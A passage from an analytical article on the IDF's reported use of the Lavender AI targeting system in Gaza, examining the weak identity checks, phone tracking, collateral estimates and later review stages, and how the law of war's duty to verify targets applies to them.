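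An officer might have caught most of these mistakes by checking more than the person's sex. The entries in the right-hand column below are reasonable guesses because the army has not published what its files contained.

| Why the marked person was the wrong one | What might have revealed it |
|---|---|
| A militant had given him the phone | An earlier recording of the militant's voice |
| He shared a militant's name and nickname | Date of birth or father's name |
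| He was related to a militant | What the two men said to each other, not how often they called |
| He was a police officer or rescue worker | His employer |
| He had left the armed wing | Recent intelligence about what he did now |
| He was under 18 | Date of birth |

Some of these checks would take days, but checking a date of birth takes seconds if it is in the file. The officer listening for a male voice already had a call open and might have needed only another minute to compare it with an older recording. But Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives, so often there may have been no older recording.

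### Following the phone home

In a hypothetical case, a plumber in Gaza City buys a phone that used to belong to a Hamas fighter. Lavender still links its number to the fighter, who has a high score. An officer listens for a few seconds, hears a man and approves the name.

Staff then had to locate the man. The officers told +972 Magazine that they copied names from Lavender's lists into "Where's Daddy?" and similar programs, which tracked thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them came home. In the first two weeks, staff entered several thousand names, including members of Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank fighters and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One source said that a few weeks later they were tracking everyone Lavender had marked.

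These programs located phones. They were not built to identify who was carrying them, but they could have exposed the mistake by accident. If Lavender gave the fighter's old address and the phone spent every night at the plumber's home across the city, the two locations would not match. Units whose software flagged calls only when a phone was near the address listed for its owner might never have heard the plumber's calls.

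A mismatch between the phone and the address would not have protected a son or brother who lived in the militant's house, because the phone would still have been at the right address. Nor would it have protected the plumber if software had worked out the address from the phone's own movements. B. said that people who received a militant's phone died in their own homes, so the mismatch can't have been reliable protection.

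A plumber mistaken for a fighter had a better chance of being cleared where Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to the flagged calls. A soldier who heard him discuss leaking pipes under a different name for an afternoon might well have doubted that he was the fighter. Facial recognition could also have shown that he wasn't. Neither method would have helped a policeman wrongly listed under his own name, number and photograph, because every technical comparison would have confirmed that he was the person on Lavender's list.

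Tracking could also add new mistakes. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) says that tools based on phone location are not accurate enough to inform military decisions, especially after so much damage to Gaza's communications network. A phone that seems to be in one house may be next door. The report also says that Human Rights Watch could not document how far the IDF combined these tools with other intelligence, so its criticism applies better to the tools than to every strike that involved them.

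### Counting everyone except the target

The collateral damage estimate came next. Kingsley reports that the military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, mostly the size of a few city blocks, and compared phone and internet use in each with prewar levels to work out what share of residents had fled.

Officers who applied that share to a building counted the people around the target and assumed he was a militant. If the target was the plumber, in a house of ten people, they would have counted nine civilians and one fighter when all ten were civilians. Without a fighter in the house, there was no military gain to weigh against the other nine lives.

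Soldiers sometimes estimated a building's occupancy without using anyone's name. One soldier told The Washington Post that his unit had to use a program to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The program showed a green light if it estimated occupancy at 25 percent or less, and the unit could then pass the building to a commander. The soldier objected that the program ignored switched-off phones and children without phones. Even if he had corrected both faults, he would have learned nothing about the man the strike was meant to kill.

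In the most careful version of the estimate, officers hacked a phone to hear who was in the room, and they might have realised that its owner was a plumber, even though they were listening for his family. But they often had no time for this with low-ranking militants, and were more likely to do it for senior commanders, whose identity was least in doubt.

An estimate could also save the plumber without anyone noticing the mistake, so a cancelled strike is not evidence that anyone had found a wrong name. If his whole family was at home, the expected deaths might have exceeded the limit, and the officers would have called off the strike. C. told +972 Magazine that in such cases "you immediately move on to the next target", because another 36,000 were waiting. The plumber would have stayed on the list, and the army could have bombed him another night, after some of his relatives had fled.

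### What a commander could see

The IDF's best argument is that an approving officer, specialists and a commander all consider a target after the analyst does. The IDF says the process includes an assessment of distinction, the legal term for telling fighters from civilians. Kingsley reports that the military said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied solely on Lavender.

Later checks can catch most of the errors that the voice check misses. If an approving officer studied the evidence on each of the 90 wrong men who passed the voice check and recognised half, 45 would be left. If a commander then did the same, about 22 would be left. Neither would need to be especially good at spotting errors, as long as each looked at the evidence himself and they did not overlook exactly the same cases.

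If they read only a line saying that an analyst had confirmed the man as a member, all 90 would still be there. Adding a lawyer and a weapons specialist would make no difference, because they would ask whether bombing a Hamas member in that house was lawful and practical. Most of what the IDF says about the later stages concerns such questions. It describes target planning as assessing "if, how and when" to strike. A commander could reconsider the man's identity when deciding whether to strike, but he would need a reason to doubt it.

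According to The Washington Post, a former senior military official said that reports to the leadership did not indicate whether a finding came from human analysts or from AI, which made the finding difficult to evaluate. Another former official said that everything "was treated as the same", and wasn't sure that the person preparing a report knew the difference. So a commander who distrusted Lavender could not have picked out the names that depended on it and asked for more evidence on them.

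These officials were talking about reports to senior commanders, and some of their worries arose before the war. The mid-ranking officers who could approve most strikes on junior operatives may have received different information. A report can also be convincing without naming the software behind it. If it quoted a man describing his own rocket squad, a commander would hardly need to know which program had found the call. But if it said only that the man was a "confirmed" operative, the commander would have had to ask how that was confirmed.

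Some commanders may have asked about the target's identity. But the IDF writes of tens of thousands of targeting missions in the war, and the officers who approved them also had to consider the weapon, the timing and the people nearby. They may naturally have assumed that the intelligence staff had already established who the target was. An intelligence officer, in turn, may have found it easier to approve a target quickly because he knew a commander would look at the case later.

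Nobody who came after the commander was in a better position to catch an error. Abraham and Szor write in +972 Magazine that pilots might say they received coordinates, dropped the bomb and flew home without knowing what they had hit. Both writers find this defence questionable, but a pilot couldn't tell a plumber from a fighter inside a building.

A last check of the target's location could have shown whether he was still there, but not who he was. In mid-November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was. Kingsley reports that the strike killed two women and that the man survived because he had left. A fresh check might have saved the women, but in the plumber's case it would only have confirmed that he was at home.

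### After the strike

In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence carried out a bomb damage assessment after striking a human target. Staff listened to relatives' phone calls to learn whether the man was dead and how many civilians had died with him. The sources told +972 Magazine that in this war the army dropped the procedure for junior operatives marked by Lavender, to save time. One officer said that the air force reported whether the building had blown up, "and that's it". So the officers did not know how many civilians they had killed in these strikes, or whether the target was among the dead.

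An assessment after the strike on the plumber might have protected other people. Staff who heard his relatives asking why anyone would bomb a plumber could have looked up his phone number and found that it had once belonged to a fighter. After a few dozen such cases, they would have known how common the problem was and could have started checking for phones that had changed hands. Without follow-up, the army could not learn from its strikes whether the 90 percent figure still held.

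The IDF denies that it ignored the results. In the rebuttal quoted by Ben Kimon, it said its hundreds of reviews came from its post-strike assessments, which cover unintended harm to civilians. Eleven officers involved in selecting targets told Kingsley that even when the military conducted reviews, it rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict. Hundreds of reviews would cover only a small percentage of tens of thousands of missions, and the military presumably chose to review incidents in which something had visibly gone wrong. The plumber's death would have looked on paper like a successful strike on a junior operative, because the bomb hit the intended house, the man on the list was inside and the number of other people was within the limit.

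The IDF has found and punished at least one mistake about identity. Kingsley reports that it dismissed two officers who oversaw a drone strike on several foreign aid workers they had mistaken for militants. People outside Gaza knew who those victims were and could say so at once. A Palestinian family would have found it much harder to prove that a dead relative was not in Hamas, and his name on a list would have counted against them.

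### How the IDF could show that the later steps worked

The most useful evidence would be a count of the people whom approving officers and commanders removed from the list because they were not members of an armed group. The IDF could publish this count without revealing names or methods. If about one person in ten was wrongly marked, as the IDF's own sample suggests, and the voice check removed only a few of them, later reviewers who caught every mistake would have rejected about 9 percent of the names they received. If they rejected almost nobody on these grounds, they caught few of the mistakes.

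Computer records might help too, if the system logged how often analysts opened the information behind a prediction. The IDF could also test the process by adding the names of people it knows are civilians, with no possibility of a strike, and counting how many are approved as targets. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way, by showing them images of weapons that aren't in the bags.

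None of this evidence is public. Israeli defence officials told Ynet that hundreds of targets had been disqualified, but the reasons they gave had nothing to do with mistaken identity. The IDF has claimed "high accuracy rates" for its methods of assessing civilian harm, but it did not give the rates, and the claim is about how many people were in a building, not whether the target was a militant.

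The officers who said nothing would catch a wrongly marked man worked in intelligence, and they may not have known about every decision a commander made afterwards. But B. approved dozens of names a day. If later reviewers had caught most of the mistakes, several of his names would have come back every day, and he would probably have noticed.

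## What the law of war requires of an identity check

The law of war lets an army attack enemy fighters and forbids it to attack civilians, but no treaty or customary rule sets a minimum time an officer must spend finding out which a person is. B.'s check was therefore not unlawful just because it took twenty seconds. Whether it was lawful depends on what else the IDF could reasonably have done to find out who the man was, and on how much doubt remained when it bombed him.

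### The rules and how they bind Israel

Under the basic rule of distinction, the parties to a war with an armed group may target only fighters and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and those civilians only while they do so, according to the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). A clerk or rescue worker who is neither remains protected from attack, even if his phone habits closely resemble a militant's.

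Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not a civilian. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) argues that this duty covers every stage at which a civilian could become a target by mistake, from choosing the software to locating the person. Otherwise, he says, an army could carefully establish that one factory was a military target and then lawfully bomb a civilian one because its pilots flew too high to tell the two apart.

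Article 57 addresses people who plan or decide on attacks, and the IDF says the officers who identify targets never decide to attack them. But commanders are responsible for the system used to identify fighters. Wolf quotes a committee that advised the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia as saying that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets. On that view, the general permission to adopt Lavender's lists matters more legally than how fast any one officer worked.

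Article 50 of the Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if his status is in doubt. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, applies this rule to Lavender, and Human Rights Watch argues that scoring a whole population creates a presumption that people are targets. The short check created that presumption, because a marked person stayed on the list unless the officer heard a woman's voice. The score alone doesn't, since an analyst could treat it as a reason to start investigating.

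Israel has not joined the Protocol, but it is still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as binding. Merriam wrote in *Inside IDF Targeting* that Israel regards most of the Protocol's targeting rules as customary, including in wars with armed groups. Few dispute that the duty to verify is customary, and Schmitt, who defends much of the IDF's position, described it that way in his Lieber Institute article. Lawyers agree less about whether the presumption in Article 50 is customary in exactly the same form, and about how much doubt triggers it.

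In *HCJ 769/02*, a 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court, sitting as the High Court of Justice, required thoroughly verified information about the identity and activity of a civilian whom the army suspects of taking part in hostilities. "The burden of proof on the army is heavy", the court wrote, and in case of doubt the army must verify carefully before it attacks.

The IDF could argue that this standard doesn't apply to junior operatives, because it regards them as members of an armed group rather than civilians who sometimes fight. But a man Lavender marked by mistake is a civilian, and an identity check is supposed to find him. It would be strange for the army to need much weaker evidence to call someone a full-time fighter than the strong evidence it needs to call him a part-time one.

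### What "feasible" means

States usually take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military needs. Wolf turns this into a comparison between the civilians a precaution would spare and its military disadvantages, such as slower operations, staff taken from other work, and real fighters who escape. He adds that this test differs from the one for collateral damage, and that the two sides need not balance exactly.

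In Wolf's example, a precaution halves the number of people whom software wrongly marks. If two in ten are wrong, the precaution removes 100 wrong names from every 1,000. If one in 100 is wrong, it removes five. An army might have to accept a delay in the first case but not in the second. At the error rate of about 10 percent that the officers reported for Lavender, halving the errors would remove 50 wrong names per 1,000. The benefit would be larger still because the IDF often bombed these people at home with their families.

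An army may sometimes skip a precaution that would put it at a military disadvantage, but it still needs good reason to consider someone a fighter before attacking him. Wolf points out that an attack without the extra precaution must still meet the minimum standard of distinction. If an officer cannot check any further and serious doubt remains about whether a man is a fighter, the officer may not approve the attack.

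The usual test is what a reasonable military commander would have done. Mimran, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War*, stresses that this means a human commander, so an army may not let software attack people by itself. He cites the Yugoslavia tribunal committee's report on NATO's 1999 bombing. Lawyers judge such a commander only by what he knew or could have found out at the time.

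The death of a civilian therefore doesn't prove a violation. Cox (2023), a former US military lawyer, objects in *The Al-Ahli Hospital Explosion in Gaza* to judging an army's compliance only by the effects of its attacks. His objection is sound, and it also means that an officer who approves a name without any evidence has not verified it, even if the man later turns out to have commanded a rocket squad.

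How long verification takes depends on the target. Schmitt writes that an officer can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, but that verifying someone who may be taking part in hostilities and isn't in a firefight takes far more effort. A suspected junior operative at home is much closer to the second example. Even an hour's review could not make up for an empty file, but twenty seconds could be enough if the file held a recording from the day before of the man discussing his unit.

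### The case against the short check

Human Rights Watch concluded in September 2024 that Israeli forces would violate the laws of war if they acted on Lavender's assessments without sufficient scrutiny or additional information and harmed civilians. It said such attacks could amount to war crimes. The conclusion is conditional because the organisation could not document how the IDF combined its tools with other intelligence.

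If B.'s account is accurate, the condition looks easy to meet. The officers say the army knew from its own sample that about one marked person in ten had no affiliation with Hamas. Wolf considers measuring the error rate the first precaution an army can take with such software, so the test counts in the IDF's favour. But once commanders knew the result, they knew there were many wrong names to find.

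It is less clear whether a one-in-ten chance of error counts as "doubt" under Article 50. Wolf does not say what probability is enough, and notes that even a uniform does not prove for certain that its wearer is a soldier. Klonowska, a researcher in international law, argues in Articles of War's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) that accepting 90 percent accuracy is a crucial legal decision, though it may look like a technical choice by engineers. I expect few commanders would accept those odds for their own soldiers, but no legal text gives a figure.

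Even if 90 percent were enough when an army could learn nothing more, the duty to verify would still require officers to read the file if they could. Wolf describes two ways for a person to check software's suggestions. He can test something the software has not considered, such as whether the target is male, or he can look at some of the underlying data and ask whether the suggestion seems right. B. did only the first, although at least some officers could easily have opened the information behind a prediction.

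The officers also seem to have had time for longer checks. The marked men were at home and not firing at anyone, and the army had apparently chosen not to assign more people to checking them. The IDF could reply that analysts' time is a legitimate military consideration, and under Wolf's test it is. But a commander would then have to weigh that time against the civilians whom longer checks would have spared, and the IDF has published nothing to show that anyone did.

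Asaf Lubin, a law professor and former Israeli intelligence analyst, told Arab News that the number of targets would have made it impossible for people to verify them properly or challenge the information. He said that the law of war assumes "an iterative process" in which people review and question a decision, and that technology helped to loosen that process.

Longer checks were probably possible, since the IDF had hundreds of officers looking for targets. That would make the length of Lavender's list a weak reason to skip them. Even if longer checks were impossible, the army had no right to bomb people whose status was seriously in doubt.

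Emelie Andersin, a researcher at Leiden University, goes further in *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, published in Articles of War. She writes that such a superficial check, even if officers made it only occasionally, "cannot, under any circumstances, constitute legal compliance with the principle of distinction". Her claim is convincing if the short check was the only examination of a man's status, but too sweeping if another officer had studied the evidence before or afterwards.

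Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published a paper on Lavender and the law of war in June 2026. According to the German news site netzpolitik.org, which interviewed them in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), they concluded that such software leads to systematic violations. Woodcock says everyone above a chosen score becomes a target.

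A threshold like this will always mark some civilians as fighters, so their deaths are a predictable result of the method. That alone can't make the method unlawful, because every way of identifying fighters produces some mistakes, including checking for uniforms. The charge of systematic violations is much stronger if a high score was enough to make someone a target. The IDF denies that it was, and officers in different units described very different standards.

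### The case for judging the whole process

Schmitt thinks criticism of the twenty seconds is "somewhat isolated from the broader targeting context". He writes that most professional armies verify targets in a series of steps, and that reviewing Lavender's output is only one of them. According to Mimran and Dahan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, the intelligence officer's suggestion should then go to a target room, where legal advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers revise it and sometimes reject it. They say legal advisers there verify the factual claims as well as the lawfulness of the attack.

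If the target room did this for junior operatives, that would answer most of the legal criticism. The law doesn't require the first person who sees a name to do all the checking, and it doesn't require certainty. Schmitt gives the standard as reasonable grounds to believe that the target is lawful, and says that the pace of battle affects what is reasonable.

Elliott calculated on Opinio Juris that the air force attacked about 36 targets an hour in the first 100 hours of its campaign in Gaza. He estimated that perhaps ten targeting lawyers were on duty at once, which would have given each of them nearly 17 minutes per target. Elliott considered careful review at that speed implausible, although some of the targets must already have been through the target bank. His figures also cover a period before the general permission to adopt Lavender's lists.

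Cox replied in the comments that a lawyer does not have to review every file. He had reviewed thousands himself and had sometimes prevented mistakes that would have killed civilians, but he called reviewing every file a best practice that is not always possible in a war as large as Gaza's. He also warned against relying on unnamed sources.

Cox may well be right about the law, but his reply weakens Mimran and Dahan's defence. They answer concerns about the first check by pointing to lawyers and other specialists who examine the target later. If lawyers could not see every file, someone else had to examine the evidence that the target was a militant.

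Defenders of the software also point out that people make mistakes without it. Wolf sees no inherent reason why software should wrongly mark more civilians than analysts do. Schmitt suggests that in some circumstances an army could violate its duty to take precautions by not using such tools, because its analysts might miss relevant intelligence. He also notes that officers often trust their own instincts too much and the machine too little. These are good reasons to use Lavender, but officers could have used it and also read the evidence, instead of making only a short check.

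Neither Schmitt nor Mimran and Dahan defend the short check B. described. Schmitt calls reports of people accepting the systems' output without further assessment "especially troubling". Mimran and Dahan call the reported practice "alarming" if the account is accurate, and want every target separately examined and approved in the target room, "without exceptions". They also think armies should conduct a legal review of tools like Lavender before using them, although they acknowledge that Israel has not joined the treaty that requires this and that it is disputed whether customary law requires it too.

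### Disagreements about law and about facts

The two sides disagree about the law less than the tone of the debate suggests:

| Question | Critics | Defenders | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must Israel do everything feasible to verify a target? | Yes | Yes | They agree |
| May an army use software like Lavender to help choose targets? | Some consider its method unfit for this | Yes, if people examine the results | Law, and what Lavender does |
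| Did the pace of the campaign leave room for proper review? | No, according to Lubin and Elliott | Schmitt says the pace affects what is reasonable; Mimran and Dahan say later stages provide the review | Facts, and how far the pace can excuse less checking |
| Did anyone later examine the evidence of membership? | The officers' accounts suggest not | The procedure requires it | Facts |
| Can a later examination make up for a superficial first check? | Andersin's wording implies not | Yes | Law |

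The defenders have the better argument on whether a later check can satisfy Article 57. The article exists to keep civilians from becoming targets, and a careful officer at a later stage can do that as well as an earlier one. But he has to examine whether the man is a militant. A lawyer who assumes he is and considers only the expected civilian harm does not make up for an inadequate identity check.

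The IDF says that relying on Lavender alone would breach its protocols. Such a breach would not relieve Israel of responsibility because, as Schmitt points out, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do even when they exceed their authority. It could, however, shift blame within the military from headquarters to a unit commander.

A state can violate its duty to verify through carelessness, but to convict a particular officer of a crime, a prosecutor would have to prove what he knew and intended. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for the war crime of attacking civilians, so Elliott is too confident when he writes that killing someone solely because a crude model linked him to Hamas would be "reckless and undeniably criminal". An officer who believed that his superiors had properly tested the list would be much harder to convict than a commander who knew its error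 rate and forbade longer checks.

### Courts and investigations

As of late 2026, no court, UN inquiry or Israeli military investigation appears to have published findings on the identity checks. Legal writers still depend on journalists' interviews. Wolf uses +972 Magazine's account only as an illustration because its accuracy is disputed. Human Rights Watch's June 2026 briefing, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, refers to the organisation's own research on Israel's tools.

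UN bodies have criticised the practice without investigating it from the inside. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, a 2026 paper, cites an April 2024 statement in which UN experts deplored the use of "purported AI" in the destruction of homes. Andersin notes that a UN commission has concluded that Israel is committing genocide, which Israel denies. That conclusion concerns the intent behind the whole campaign and doesn't establish how officers confirmed that a particular man was a militant.

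The main international court cases also concern other questions. South Africa's case at the International Court of Justice is about genocide. In November 2024, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The warrants relate mainly to depriving civilians of food and other essentials.

Human Rights Watch sent the IDF detailed questions about its digital tools on 13 May 2024 and had received no reply by September. Human Rights Watch (2024) called for impartial investigations into whether the tools had unlawfully contributed to civilian deaths. The IDF says it has reviewed hundreds of incidents, but has not said whether any review examined how officers confirmed a target's membership.

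In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government* (2006), Israel's Supreme Court said that the military should examine each targeted killing beforehand and that an independent investigation should follow. The findings would be open to the court's review.
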